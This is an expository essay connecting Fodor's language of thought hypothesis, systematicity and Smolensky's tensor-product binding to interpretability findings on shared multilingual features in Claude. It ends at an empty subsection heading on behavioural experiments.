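# Multilingual Features in Language Models and the Language of Thought Debate

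## The language of thought, systematicity, and features shared between languages

The language of thought hypothesis holds that thinking is computation over inner representations that have parts and a syntax (rules for combining the parts), and whose meaning is fixed by the parts and their arrangement. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the theory its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975), though William of Ockham and other medieval philosophers held related views. Rival theories explain the mind by networks of simple connected units, without inner sentences. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, are networks of that general kind. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that parts of Claude respond to the same concept whether it appears in English, French or Chinese, and the company used Fodor's phrase to describe the finding. Whether the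 finding bears on Fodor's theory depends on what the theory requires and exactly what the researchers observed.

### An inner language that nobody speaks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses the belief that whales are mammals as its standard example. On Fodor's view, a person with this belief stands in a particular relation to an inner sentence, which contains one inner word that denotes whales and another that denotes mammals. Someone who merely hopes that whales are mammals stands in a different relation to the same sentence. Philosophers call the inner language Mentalese. Reasoning turns some inner sentences into others. For example, from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale", the mind produces "Moby Dick is a mammal". In Fodor's version, this operation responds only to the form of the sentences, much as a computer does, yet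 it leads from truths to truths. Part of the theory's appeal was that it showed how a physical object could reason.

Fodor's main argument that English speakers do not think in English concerns how children learn to speak. A child who learns the word "cat" has to arrive at something like the hypothesis that "cat" denotes cats, and needs a medium in which to frame that hypothesis before the English word is available. Learning a first spoken language therefore presupposes an inner one, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes as common to the whole species. Fodor held that children do not have to learn this inner language, Mentalese, because it is innate. Many philosophers have been unwilling to accept this and have looked for accounts of concept learning that do not involve testing hypotheses.

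There are other reasons to distinguish Mentalese from speech. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the hypothesis is compatible with reasoning in creatures that have no spoken language. Mentalese presumably has no pronunciation either, and thinkers cannot observe it by introspection. The voice people hear in their heads when they rehearse a sentence is in a language such as English or Haitian Creole, and on this theory thinking produces that voice but occurs in Mentalese.

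### John, Mary and two kinds of machine

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. They contrasted knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. This never happens to native speakers, and Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thought is systematic in the same way.

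Productivity is the capacity to form and understand an unlimited number of new thoughts or sentences from finite means. A person who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "John loves Mary's sister" and "John loves Mary's sister's neighbour", and the sentence can always be made longer. Because memory and lifespan are limited, productivity is a claim about what people could do in principle, and sceptics have not accepted it. Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to argue from systematicity because it does not require this idealisation.

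A system of representations is compositional if the meaning of each complex representation depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Defenders of the language of thought use compositionality to explain two abilities of thinkers, systematicity and productivity. If "John", "loves" and "Mary" are reusable parts that keep their meanings wherever they occur, then a mind that can think that John loves Mary already has what it needs to think that Mary loves John.

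The thoughts "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" involve the same concepts (John, Mary and loving) but arrange them differently. Each thought has two roles, the person who loves and the person who is loved, and whatever occupies a role is its filler. A mind that can tell the two thoughts apart must therefore keep track of who fills which role, as well as which concepts are involved. Binding is the name for whatever in a system keeps track of who fills which role.

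Fodor and Pylyshyn used two toy machines to show how the two camps differ. Both machines infer A from "A and B". The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, it writes P. This one rule covers every case, however long P and Q are, and the symbol for A is part of the symbol for "A and B". This is a classical architecture, a system that computes by applying rules to complex symbols that physically contain their parts. The second machine is a network in which a node labeled "A and B" can excite a node labeled "A". No part of the first node means A. Its label does have parts, but the label is only a note for human readers, and erasing it would not change how the network runs.

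Connectionism explains cognition using networks that consist of many simple units and learn the strengths of the connections between them. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such networks cannot explain why thought is systematic unless they merely implement a classical machine. Connectionists have disputed this ever since.

### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that comes from the connectionist side of the debate. A transformer takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, for each one. The model then maintains one vector for every position in the text.

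The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. If h is the vector when it enters a layer, then what leaves the layer is

h + a + m,

where a is the contribution of the layer's attention component and m is the contribution of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a bank of artificial neurons. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, the vector is a running sum of everything that the layers so far have contributed. Engineers call this sum the residual stream, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The list of numbers that the model computes for a piece of text at a given layer is an activation.

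The MLP works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. For each position, attention assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then brings in a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "John loves Mary because she", attention lets the position of "she" draw on the vector at "Mary". Any part of the model's computation that depends on how one word relates to another relies on attention, so attention matters a good deal to how models represent who loves whom.

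After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the process again. Training adjusts the connection strengths over huge quantities of text until the predictions are good, and nobody writes grammatical rules or a list of concepts into the system.

### Features, and how researchers find them

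This design has no designated place for the concept of smallness or for John. Neither is likely to have its own neuron, because single neurons typically perform several seemingly unrelated functions, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Researchers think this is partly due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

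An example with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The test for a concept is the dot product of the activation with its arrow, ignoring negative results. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the test correctly detects that concept alone, even though neither neuron represents a single concept. If two concepts are present, each registers at half its strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the test detects none of them. Adding extra concepts therefore works as long as only a few are active at a time. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more directions that barely interfere with one another.

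A feature is a direction or unit that researchers recover from a model's activations and that responds to an identifiable property of the text. The best-known tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite activations. Given an activation x, it produces a set of strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative, and tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

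x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant and the d's are the dictionary's directions, which the autoencoder learns at the same time. Training penalises the reconstruction error and, in the basic version, the sum of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so each activation is expressed as a sum of a few features. Researchers then collect the passages where a feature is most active and give it a label such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

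Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude with a related tool called a cross-layer transcoder. It replaces the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features across all layers, so that researchers can trace how one feature influences the next. The method leaves part of the model's computation unexplained on every prompt, and it takes the attention weights from the original model without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

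Fodor and Pylyshyn's remark about labels also applies here. That the phrase "say a capital" has parts does not mean that the feature has parts, or that the model computes with anything inside the feature that corresponds to the word "capital".

Measuring when a feature is active does not show whether it affects what the model writes. A feature could be active whenever the text concerns sport and still have no effect on the output. An intervention tests for an effect by changing an activation or feature inside the running model and observing what follows. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a simple case, in which researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", they could read a pattern linked to that word. The pattern might have been only a trace of a decision made elsewhere in the model, so they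 replaced it with an equally strong pattern for rugby and left everything else alone. Claude then answered "rugby", which shows that the pattern affected the answer.

### What Anthropic claimed in March 2025

Some features, here called shared multilingual features, respond to the same content in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues found many of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, partly by asking it for the opposite of "small" in three languages. Philosophers have paid attention to one sentence in Anthropic's public summary of that work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025): Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages ..." The quotation marks around "language of thought" are Anthropic's. The summary later describes this as "a shared abstract space where meanings exist", in which thinking can happen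 before translation into a particular language.

The wording is cautious. "Sometimes" restricts the claim to some of the model's processing, and "a kind of" leaves open how close the likeness to Fodor's idea is meant to be. Retellings did not always keep both qualifiers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, for instance, omits "sometimes" and states that Claude "appears to use" a language-independent representation.

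Even with its hedges, the sentence can be read as making either of two claims. The first is that Claude's inner representations are neutral between languages, so that the same features serve English, French and Chinese, rather than Claude having a separate store of concepts for each language or turning everything into English first. Lindsey and colleagues favour a qualified form of this claim, in which the middle layers use multilingual features but English is still privileged as the default output language.

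The other claim is that the representations have the structure of a language, with reusable parts, a syntax, and meanings that depend on both. This is the claim that matters to Fodor's hypothesis, and it does not follow from neutrality. A photograph of a red dog is neutral, since it is as useful to a French speaker as to a Chinese speaker, but it lacks the structure of a sentence. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes, nobody can remove the red from the picture the way one can delete the word "red" from "a red dog". A machine that did all its reasoning in English sentences, on the other hand, would have linguistic structure without being neutral. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew a similar distinction in 1988 between theories that posit symbols and theories that posit a system of symbols with a combinatorial syntax. In their view, only the latter are committed to a language of thought.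 Features for "small", "large" and "opposite" that are common to every language could therefore be no more than a shared vocabulary.

Some scientists see hints of the stronger claim. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss a set of activation patterns in Claude that are "spiky", meaning roughly that they are close to zero most of the time and occasionally very large. They argue that a continuous system emulating discrete symbols should look like this, and they connect it with their own proposal that human thought relies on a "quasi-symbolic language of thought". They only recommend that others explore the parallel. Discreteness would supply only the symbols, and a language of thought also needs a syntax.

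Shared multilingual features raise two questions. The first is whether they support the language of thought hypothesis, count against it, or concern a different subject altogether. The second is how far whatever compositional structure models have makes their values extend reliably to situations and languages that training did not cover. This matters in practice because developers train models to behave well on a limited set of examples, in some languages far more than in others, and rely on that behavior generalizing. If a model represents deception as a component that it can combine with any speaker, victim and language, there is some reason to expect that it will generalize. But if the model has learned only separate responses to particular cases, good behavior in one case is weak evidence about the next.

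## Theoretical arguments: what a language of thought requires

A vocabulary that works equally well for English, French and Chinese could still lack a grammar. Most of the literature on what else a language of thought requires goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument from systematicity.

### The argument and its dilemma

Both camps accept that thinking involves states that represent the world. Connectionists commit themselves to this whenever they label a node with what it represents, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, so the disagreement concerns how the representing states relate to one another. From there the argument takes six steps:

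1. Thinking that John loves Mary means being in a state that represents John as loving Mary.
2. Any mind that can be in this state can also be in a state that represents Mary as loving John, and this is not a coincidence.
3. A theory of the mind's architecture has to explain why it is not a coincidence.
4. If the two states have the same parts, and the parts mean the same in both, then a mind with one ability already has what it needs for the other.
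5. If the states have no meaningful parts, the theory gives no reason why the two abilities should go together.
6. A network whose states have such parts, and whose operations respond to them, implements a classical architecture.

Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If their networks lack structured representations, connectionism cannot explain systematicity. If the networks have them, connectionism explains how a brain might run a classical architecture, but it is not a rival theory of thought.

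The evidence that the two abilities always go together comes mainly from the systematicity of language, since most psychologists assume that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals. If animal minds were unsystematic, it should be common to find a creature that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but can never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted this was an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet on the answer. They called minds with such gaps "punctate" and claimed that they do not occur. A creature with a punctate mind might be able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and nothing else.

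The parts that thoughts share must also keep the same meaning from one thought to the next. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" usually mean does not help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died. Inference also depends on constant meanings. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" refers to the same relation each time. Two different relations would not support the inference just because both were transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but the fact that rabbits are furrier than Ferraris implies nothing about speed. Connectionists were inclined to deny that meanings are constant. Smolensky, for example, had suggested that a network would represent coffee differently in a can, in a tree and with a man.

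A mind that can draw one inference should also be able to draw others of the same form. The classical machine uses a single rule to simplify both "P and Q" and "P and Q and R", but in a network with a separate node for each premise, a designer could include one inference and leave out the other. Connectionist theory does not exclude the minds Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined, one that could simplify premises with one, three or five parts but not two, four or six, and another that could simplify only the premises it had acquired on a Tuesday.

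The last step of the argument depends on a distinction between levels. A VAX, a common computer of the 1980s, is a network of switches that excite one another at the lower level and a classical machine that manipulates symbols at the higher level. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as an account of the lower level, but they insisted that in a classical architecture the structure of the representations causes what the system does. A system that stores structured expressions but whose operations do not depend on that structure is not classical. For a language model, a researcher would therefore have to find sentence-like structure in an activation and also show that this structure causes what the model does.

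Some philosophers reject the premise that language and thought are systematic. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, defines a language as systematic only if expressions of the same grammatical kind can always replace one another. English often fails this test. One can say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", and "The basket is full" but not "John is fond". Johnson argues that thought is not systematic either. The examples show that a blanket claim of systematicity is false of English, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about exchanging John and Mary, which Fodor and Pylyshyn used most. They also concern which strings of words are grammatical, and although "John put his gear" is bad English, it is hard to believe that there is a corresponding thought that nobody can think.

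### Four sentences in a lookup table

A network can behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this, since they allowed that a network could implement a classical machine. But they asked for an explanation of why every mind behaves systematically.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a thought experiment to distinguish systematic behavior from an explanation of it. In it, a population of minds has a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is Ann, b is Bill and R is "saw", these are "Ann saw Ann", "Ann saw Bill", "Bill saw Ann" and "Bill saw Bill". The simplest way to build such a mind is probably a lookup table with four entries. The table handles every sentence of the language, so its behavior is perfectly systematic. But it could just as well have had three entries, so it doesn't explain why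 all four are there, or why every mind in the population has the same four. Analyzing the sentences into two names and a relation does explain this, because a mind that can put either name on either side of R gets all four sentences and no others.

As Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge, the table might still correctly describe how each mind stores its sentences. They claim only that some level of analysis must mention a, b and R to explain the pattern. A connectionist also can't explain it just by adding a rule that networks with a node for aRb always have one for bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this reply and answered that one would also have to describe the mechanism that enforces the rule.

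On this view, no test score can meet the challenge, because two systems may get the same score even if something explains it in only one of them. In a 2023 paper, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network to combine invented words and argued that it met the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas raise this objection to the paper, along with others based on experiments.

The thought experiment concerns a whole population, which matters for language models because a single model that handles "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" might have memorised both. If every model above a certain size handles nearly all such pairs, including pairs of names that never appeared together in training, that regularity needs an explanation. Training could explain it, even if the design of the untrained network does not. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered only the design, because they regarded learning in networks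 as a kind of statistical modelling that could not produce structure.

### Why a set of features is not enough

One connectionist proposal from the 1980s treats the thought that John loves Mary as a set of active features: {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. Nothing in the set has internal structure, and "John-subject" is a primitive label, like "has a handle". Researchers now describe language models in a similar way, using sparse autoencoders to list which features are active in an activation and how strongly. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections to feature sets are therefore relevant to these descriptions too.

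Such a set distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but it becomes ambiguous when there are two relations. The set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} represents both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". "Mary-patient" indicates that somebody does something to Mary, but not whether they love or hate her.

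A designer could fix this with more specific features, such as one for being the agent who loves Mary, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, roughly 4 × 10¹⁷. That is more than ten billion times the 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used to describe Claude. Even the specific features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". The feature set also leaves systematicity unexplained, because "John-agent" has no more in common with "John-patient" than with "has a handle".

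Fodor and Pylyshyn also warned against treating a concept's features as its constituents. Suppose that a network represents a cup by activating several features, one of which is "has a handle". This feature is part of the definition of "cup", just as "unmarried" is part of the definition of "bachelor". But the word "unmarried" does not occur inside the word "bachelor" in the way that "Mary" occurs inside "John loves Mary". Breaking an activation down into features for smallness, animals and plurals might therefore reveal a great deal about the content of the model's concepts but nothing about syntax.

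### Smolensky's sums

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky took up the challenge of representing roles in a network without a separate unit for every pairing of role and filler. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, reports that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method gives every filler a vector and every role a vector, multiplies each filler by its role, and adds up the results. The multiplication is the tensor product, written ⊗. If v has n numbers and w has m numbers, then v ⊗ w is the list of all n × m products of a number from v with a number from w. A structure in which fillers f₁, f₂ and so on occupy roles r₁, r₂ and so on has the representation

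f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The smallest example needs only two numbers for each vector. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of beloved (0, 1). The verb can stay out of the calculation, since it would contribute the same amount to both sentences. For "John loves Mary":

John ⊗ lover = (1×1, 1×0, 0×1, 0×0) = (1, 0, 0, 0)

Mary ⊗ beloved = (0×0, 0×1, 1×0, 1×1) = (0, 0, 0, 1)

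Sum = (1, 0, 0, 1)

For "Mary loves John":

Mary ⊗ lover = (0×1, 0×0, 1×1, 1×0) = (0, 0, 1, 0)

John ⊗ beloved = (1×0, 1×1, 0×0, 0×1) = (0, 1, 0, 0)

Sum = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The two thoughts now have different vectors because multiplying before adding ties each person to a role. Addition alone would give both thoughts the same vector. John + Mary is (1, 1) whoever loves whom, and adding the two role vectors as well gives (2, 2) in both cases.

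A network can also recover the fillers. If the four numbers are written as two rows of two, the dot products of the rows with the vector for lover, (1, 0), give the vector for whoever fills that role. For "John loves Mary", the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dot products are 1 and 0, which form (1, 0), the vector for John. For "Mary loves John", the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the dot products form (0, 1), the vector for Mary.

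With vectors as simple as these, each of the four numbers stands for one pairing, such as John as lover, and the scheme is the same as the feature set. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, treats this as a trivial special case. His method becomes interesting when the role vectors spread over several units. Let lover be (0.6, 0.8) and beloved (0.8, −0.6), and leave John and Mary as they were. "John loves Mary" is then (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6) and "Mary loves John" is (0.8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8). All four numbers are nonzero in both thoughts, and no single number stands for John as lover. The same procedure still recovers the lover from "John loves Mary". The dot products of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) with the vector for lover are 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which together give the vector for John.

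Smolensky showed that fillers can be recovered exactly if each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If a network has to hold more roles than it can give linearly independent vectors, the fillers gradually become harder to recover as roles are added. Similar roles can have similar vectors, so a network might apply what it learns about lovers to admirers. The scheme also allows structures inside structures, because a role can itself be a tensor product, but each added level multiplies the size of the representation. With 1,000 numbers for each filler and 10 for each role, one level of structure takes 10,000 numbers and two levels take 100,000.

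This addresses much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" involve the same four ingredients, so a network that can form one sum can also form the other. Adding hating causes no confusion with loving, as long as the two relations have different roles. Smolensky nevertheless denied that he was merely implementing a classical machine, which he thought would be as brittle as any other symbolic system. He wanted networks to have the structured representations of a classical architecture but to process the whole vector at once, with many weak constraints jointly determining the answer. He thought step-by-step rules describe this process only approximately.

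### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued that Smolensky's vectors lack constituents in the sense a language of thought requires. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general principle, which Fodor applied to mental events, that whenever a complex representation occurs, its constituents occur too. But when a network is in the state (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6), only those four numbers occur. The vectors John ⊗ lover and Mary ⊗ beloved appear only in the theorist's description of the state as their sum, and countless other pairs of vectors have the same sum. Something that does not occur cannot cause anything, so according to Fodor and McLaughlin, Smolensky's constituents cannot explain what the network does.

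They also objected that the theory does not make systematicity necessary. A designer can build a systematic network that uses tensor products, but could equally build one that is not systematic. The theory is "absolutely indifferent" between the two, in a phrase of theirs quoted in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026). On their view, an explanation has to show that systematicity follows from the architecture as a matter of law. Hadley observes that if this analysis is right, it is doubtful whether any other existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

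Arithmetic partly answers the complaint that the parts do not occur. Suppose that the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. Since W(x + y) = Wx + Wy, the John ⊗ lover part of the sum has the same effect at that step as it would have alone. The sum can be divided in other ways, but the rest of the network determines which division is right. If later layers take the dot product with the vector for lover, as in the procedure above, then the network treats the sum as having a lover in it.

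An intervention could test this. In the simplest version of the example, "John loves Mary" is (1, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting John ⊗ lover and adding Mary ⊗ lover turns it into (0, 0, 1, 1), which stands for "Mary loves Mary". If a network then reports that Mary loves herself, and its other beliefs stay the same, the removed part functioned as a constituent should.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's own remarks about computers also make it hard to insist that the parts of an expression must sit side by side. They noted that two adjacent symbols in an expression may be stored far apart in a VAX computer's memory, since they need to be adjacent only in how the machine uses them. If adjacency does not depend on physical layout, it is not obvious why superimposing symbols should prevent them from being present. Some philosophers conclude that concatenation, the stringing together of separate symbols, was never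 essential to the language of thought hypothesis. Networks like Smolensky's would then be a new and unexpected kind of language of thought rather than an alternative to one.

By the early 1990s there was little agreement on what Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument had established. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, noted that many connectionists were already building structured representations, and inferred that such representations could not be the main point of disagreement. Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, held that the argument fails but that the counterexamples proposed by Smolensky, Tim van Gelder and David Chalmers do not refute its conclusion. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, wrote that they knew of no leading classicist who had conceded in print that a network had met the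 challenge.

The participants were arguing about networks that people had designed by hand or trained on tiny artificial tasks. We need experiments on large trained models to find out whether they bind fillers to roles in anything like Smolensky's way.

### Gaps in a classical machine

The demand for necessity is hard for classical theories to meet as well. Eponon and colleagues set out an argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who describes a machine that writes sentences using the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program permits "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but forbids all three reversals. The machine is classical because its sentences literally contain their words, and the meaning of each sentence depends only on the words and their arrangement. Yet it can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John, so compositionality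 does not entail systematicity.

A recursive grammar, one whose rules can apply to their own output, guarantees some systematic relations between representations, but not the kind at issue. If a machine can always put "not" in front of a sentence, then whenever it can represent S, it can also represent not-S and not-not-S. The same machine could add any number of negations to "John loves Mary" and still be unable to represent "Mary loves John".

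Aizawa compares both sides with the astronomer Ptolemy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who placed the earth at the centre, could accommodate this by adding an assumption that ties the motions of the two planets to that of the sun, but nothing else in his theory required that assumption. In Copernicus's theory, the fact follows from Mercury and Venus orbiting closer to the sun than the earth does. A connectionist who adds the assumption that networks happen to be systematic is in Ptolemy's position, and so is a classicist who adds the assumption that the mind's grammar happens to have no gaps.

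Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that classical systems are systematic by default, whereas networks are not. Suppose a language has three names, Ann, Bill and Claire, and the relation "x introduced y to z". The simplest rule allows any name in any place and yields 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sentences. To create gaps, one has to divide the names into classes. For example, if only Ann may go first and only Bill and Claire may follow, 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 sentences remain. This restricted language needs a longer grammar, and someone would have to justify the extra clauses.

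This claim is weaker than Fodor and McLaughlin's, because it treats systematicity as a default rather than a law. If we expect no gaps because a grammar without them is simpler, then a trained network might be systematic for a similar reason. With 100 names and 10 relations, there are 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 possible thoughts about who does what to whom, but only 110 ingredients. A network with limited capacity that has to handle all these thoughts does better to reuse parts than to store each thought separately. This advantage disappears with only four sentences, which is why a table suits Goodale and Mascarenhas's example so well. The argument gives a reason to expect shared parts in a large model but doesn't guarantee them, and the only way to find out whether training has produced them is to examine the model.

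Eponon and colleagues draw a more pessimistic lesson for AI. They compare techniques such as training on human feedback, or prompting a model to write out its reasoning, to Ptolemy's extra assumption, because these techniques produce good behavior that the architecture does not require. But if Aizawa is right, no known architecture requires that behavior, so the comparison gives no special reason to distrust neural networks.

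### Six marks of a language of thought

If neither side can derive systematicity from its basic principles, it makes sense to ask directly which properties a language of thought has and whether a given system has them. In *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defend their earlier survey, in which they found evidence of abstract, symbolic, compositional codes across the cognitive sciences. The survey lists six marks of such a code. In their view, these properties tend to occur together, but a system can have some of them without the rest.

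- Discrete constituents. The representation has separable parts, so that something can remove or replace one of them and leave the others as they were, as with the words of a sentence.
- Role-filler independence. John is the same symbol whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever occupies it. Smolensky's sums have this property by construction, while features such as "John-subject" lack it.
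- Predicate-argument structure. The representation applies a property or relation to particular things. A mind that merely associates John, Mary and love does not yet represent anyone as loving anyone.
- Logical operators. The system has counterparts of "not", "and", "or" and "if", which apply to whole thoughts of any content.
- Inferential promiscuity. The same representation can enter into many different inferences, rather than serving a single task.
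- Abstract content. The representation stands for a category such as dogs without also specifying how a particular dog looks or sounds.

Some marks matter more to the hypothesis than others. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument relies mainly on separable parts that can change roles and on operations that respond to them. Logical operators are more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a minimal version of the hypothesis that requires compositional mental representations and treats logical structure as a further commitment, which most defenders accept. Maps, for example, are compositional but lack logical structure. Their parts combine in a meaningful way, but the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is "this map or that one".

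Shared multilingual features bear most directly on abstract content, one of the six marks of a language of thought. A feature that responds to smallness in English, French and Chinese is not tied to the spelling or sound of any one word, so it is evidence of abstract content. But a model could have such features and lack the other five marks.

### A language of thought without digital symbols

Fodor's version of the hypothesis compares the mind to a digital computer, but this comparison can be separated from the claim about language-like structure. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes four claims in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*. The weakest, representational version holds that some mental states represent in a language-like way, as Ockham believed. The computational version adds that the mind computes over these representations. This version can be classical,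 with digital representations and computations, or nonclassical, with representations and computations that are not digital.

Piccinini sets a low minimum for being language-like, which doesn't require strings of digits. A system needs constituents that work as subjects and predicates, and it must be able to combine them into the equivalent of simple sentences and combine those into complex ones.

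Piccinini argues for the nonclassical version by elimination. Any language of thought needs hardware that can process it, and human thought runs on nervous systems. He holds that enough is known about nervous systems to rule out the classical version, because neurons do not encode information digitally or process it as a digital computer does. The remaining version is a modest claim about thinking that supports natural language and in turn draws on it. Some neural representations involved in such thinking mirror part of the structure of natural language, while the ordinary neural computations that process them respond to many features besides syntax.

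Classicists usually reply that neuroscience reveals only how the brain implements its symbols. Piccinini thinks this overlooks the computational architecture, a level between an algorithm and its hardware, such as the processor and memory of an ordinary computer. An algorithm can run only on a suitable architecture, so evidence about the brain's architecture limits which algorithms and representations the brain could be using. His argument has force against anyone who treats implementation as irrelevant. It is less decisive against Fodor and Pylyshyn's observation that a system can be a network at one level and a symbol processor at a higher one. Ruling this out for the brain would require showing that no arrangement of neurons amounts to digital symbols at any level.

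Language models complicate the classification. Their hardware is digital, but that does not determine how they represent John and Mary, just as the switches in a VAX do not make it a connectionist machine. At the level where a model's activations carry meaning, it computes with vectors whose values vary almost continuously. If such a model has language-like structure, Piccinini's nonclassical version describes it more naturally. The same experiment could then support Ockham's claim about inner language without supporting Fodor's claim about symbols.

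### What would count as evidence inside a model

These arguments imply that the structure has to affect what the model does, so the best evidence comes from interventions. They also imply that researchers do not need to find a rule of grammar written down in the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that a classical machine may have its rules wired in, and that only the representations the rules operate on must be explicit.

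The table applies each mark to a model that has just read a text about who loves whom.

| Mark | Observation that would count for it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Replacing the representation of John with that of Peter changes the model's answers about John and leaves everything else alone. | Every replacement disturbs the rest of the thought, or each whole sentence has its own unrelated representation. |
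| Role-filler independence | One vector for John works in both roles, and a vector for "lover" works with names that researchers did not use to find it. | John as lover and John as beloved are unrelated features, and findings about one name do not carry over to others. |
| Predicate-argument structure | After "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", an intervention can change who loves Mary without changing who hates Sally. | The activation records which people and relations occur, and the model guesses who did what from which pairing is more common. |
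| Logical operators | One component for "not" reverses the model's judgment on many unrelated subjects, and applying it twice restores the original judgment. | Negation has a separate feature for each subject, or the supposed component tracks only a negative tone. |
| Inferential promiscuity | A single change to who loves whom alters the model's answers, summaries and further inferences in matching ways. | The change affects one kind of question, and the model continues to reason elsewhere as if nothing had happened. |
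| Abstract content | The same component serves for a word, its paraphrases and its translations, and its value in one language works in another. | The component follows spelling or a single language, and moving its value between languages spoils the output. |

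## Behavioural experiments: recombining known parts and changing the language

If a model has a language of thought built from reusable parts, it should cope with new combinations of parts it already knows. If those parts are neutral between languages, it should also give the same answer to a question whether it is asked in English, Chinese or Arabic. Researchers can test both predictions without looking inside the model.

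### New words in old sentences

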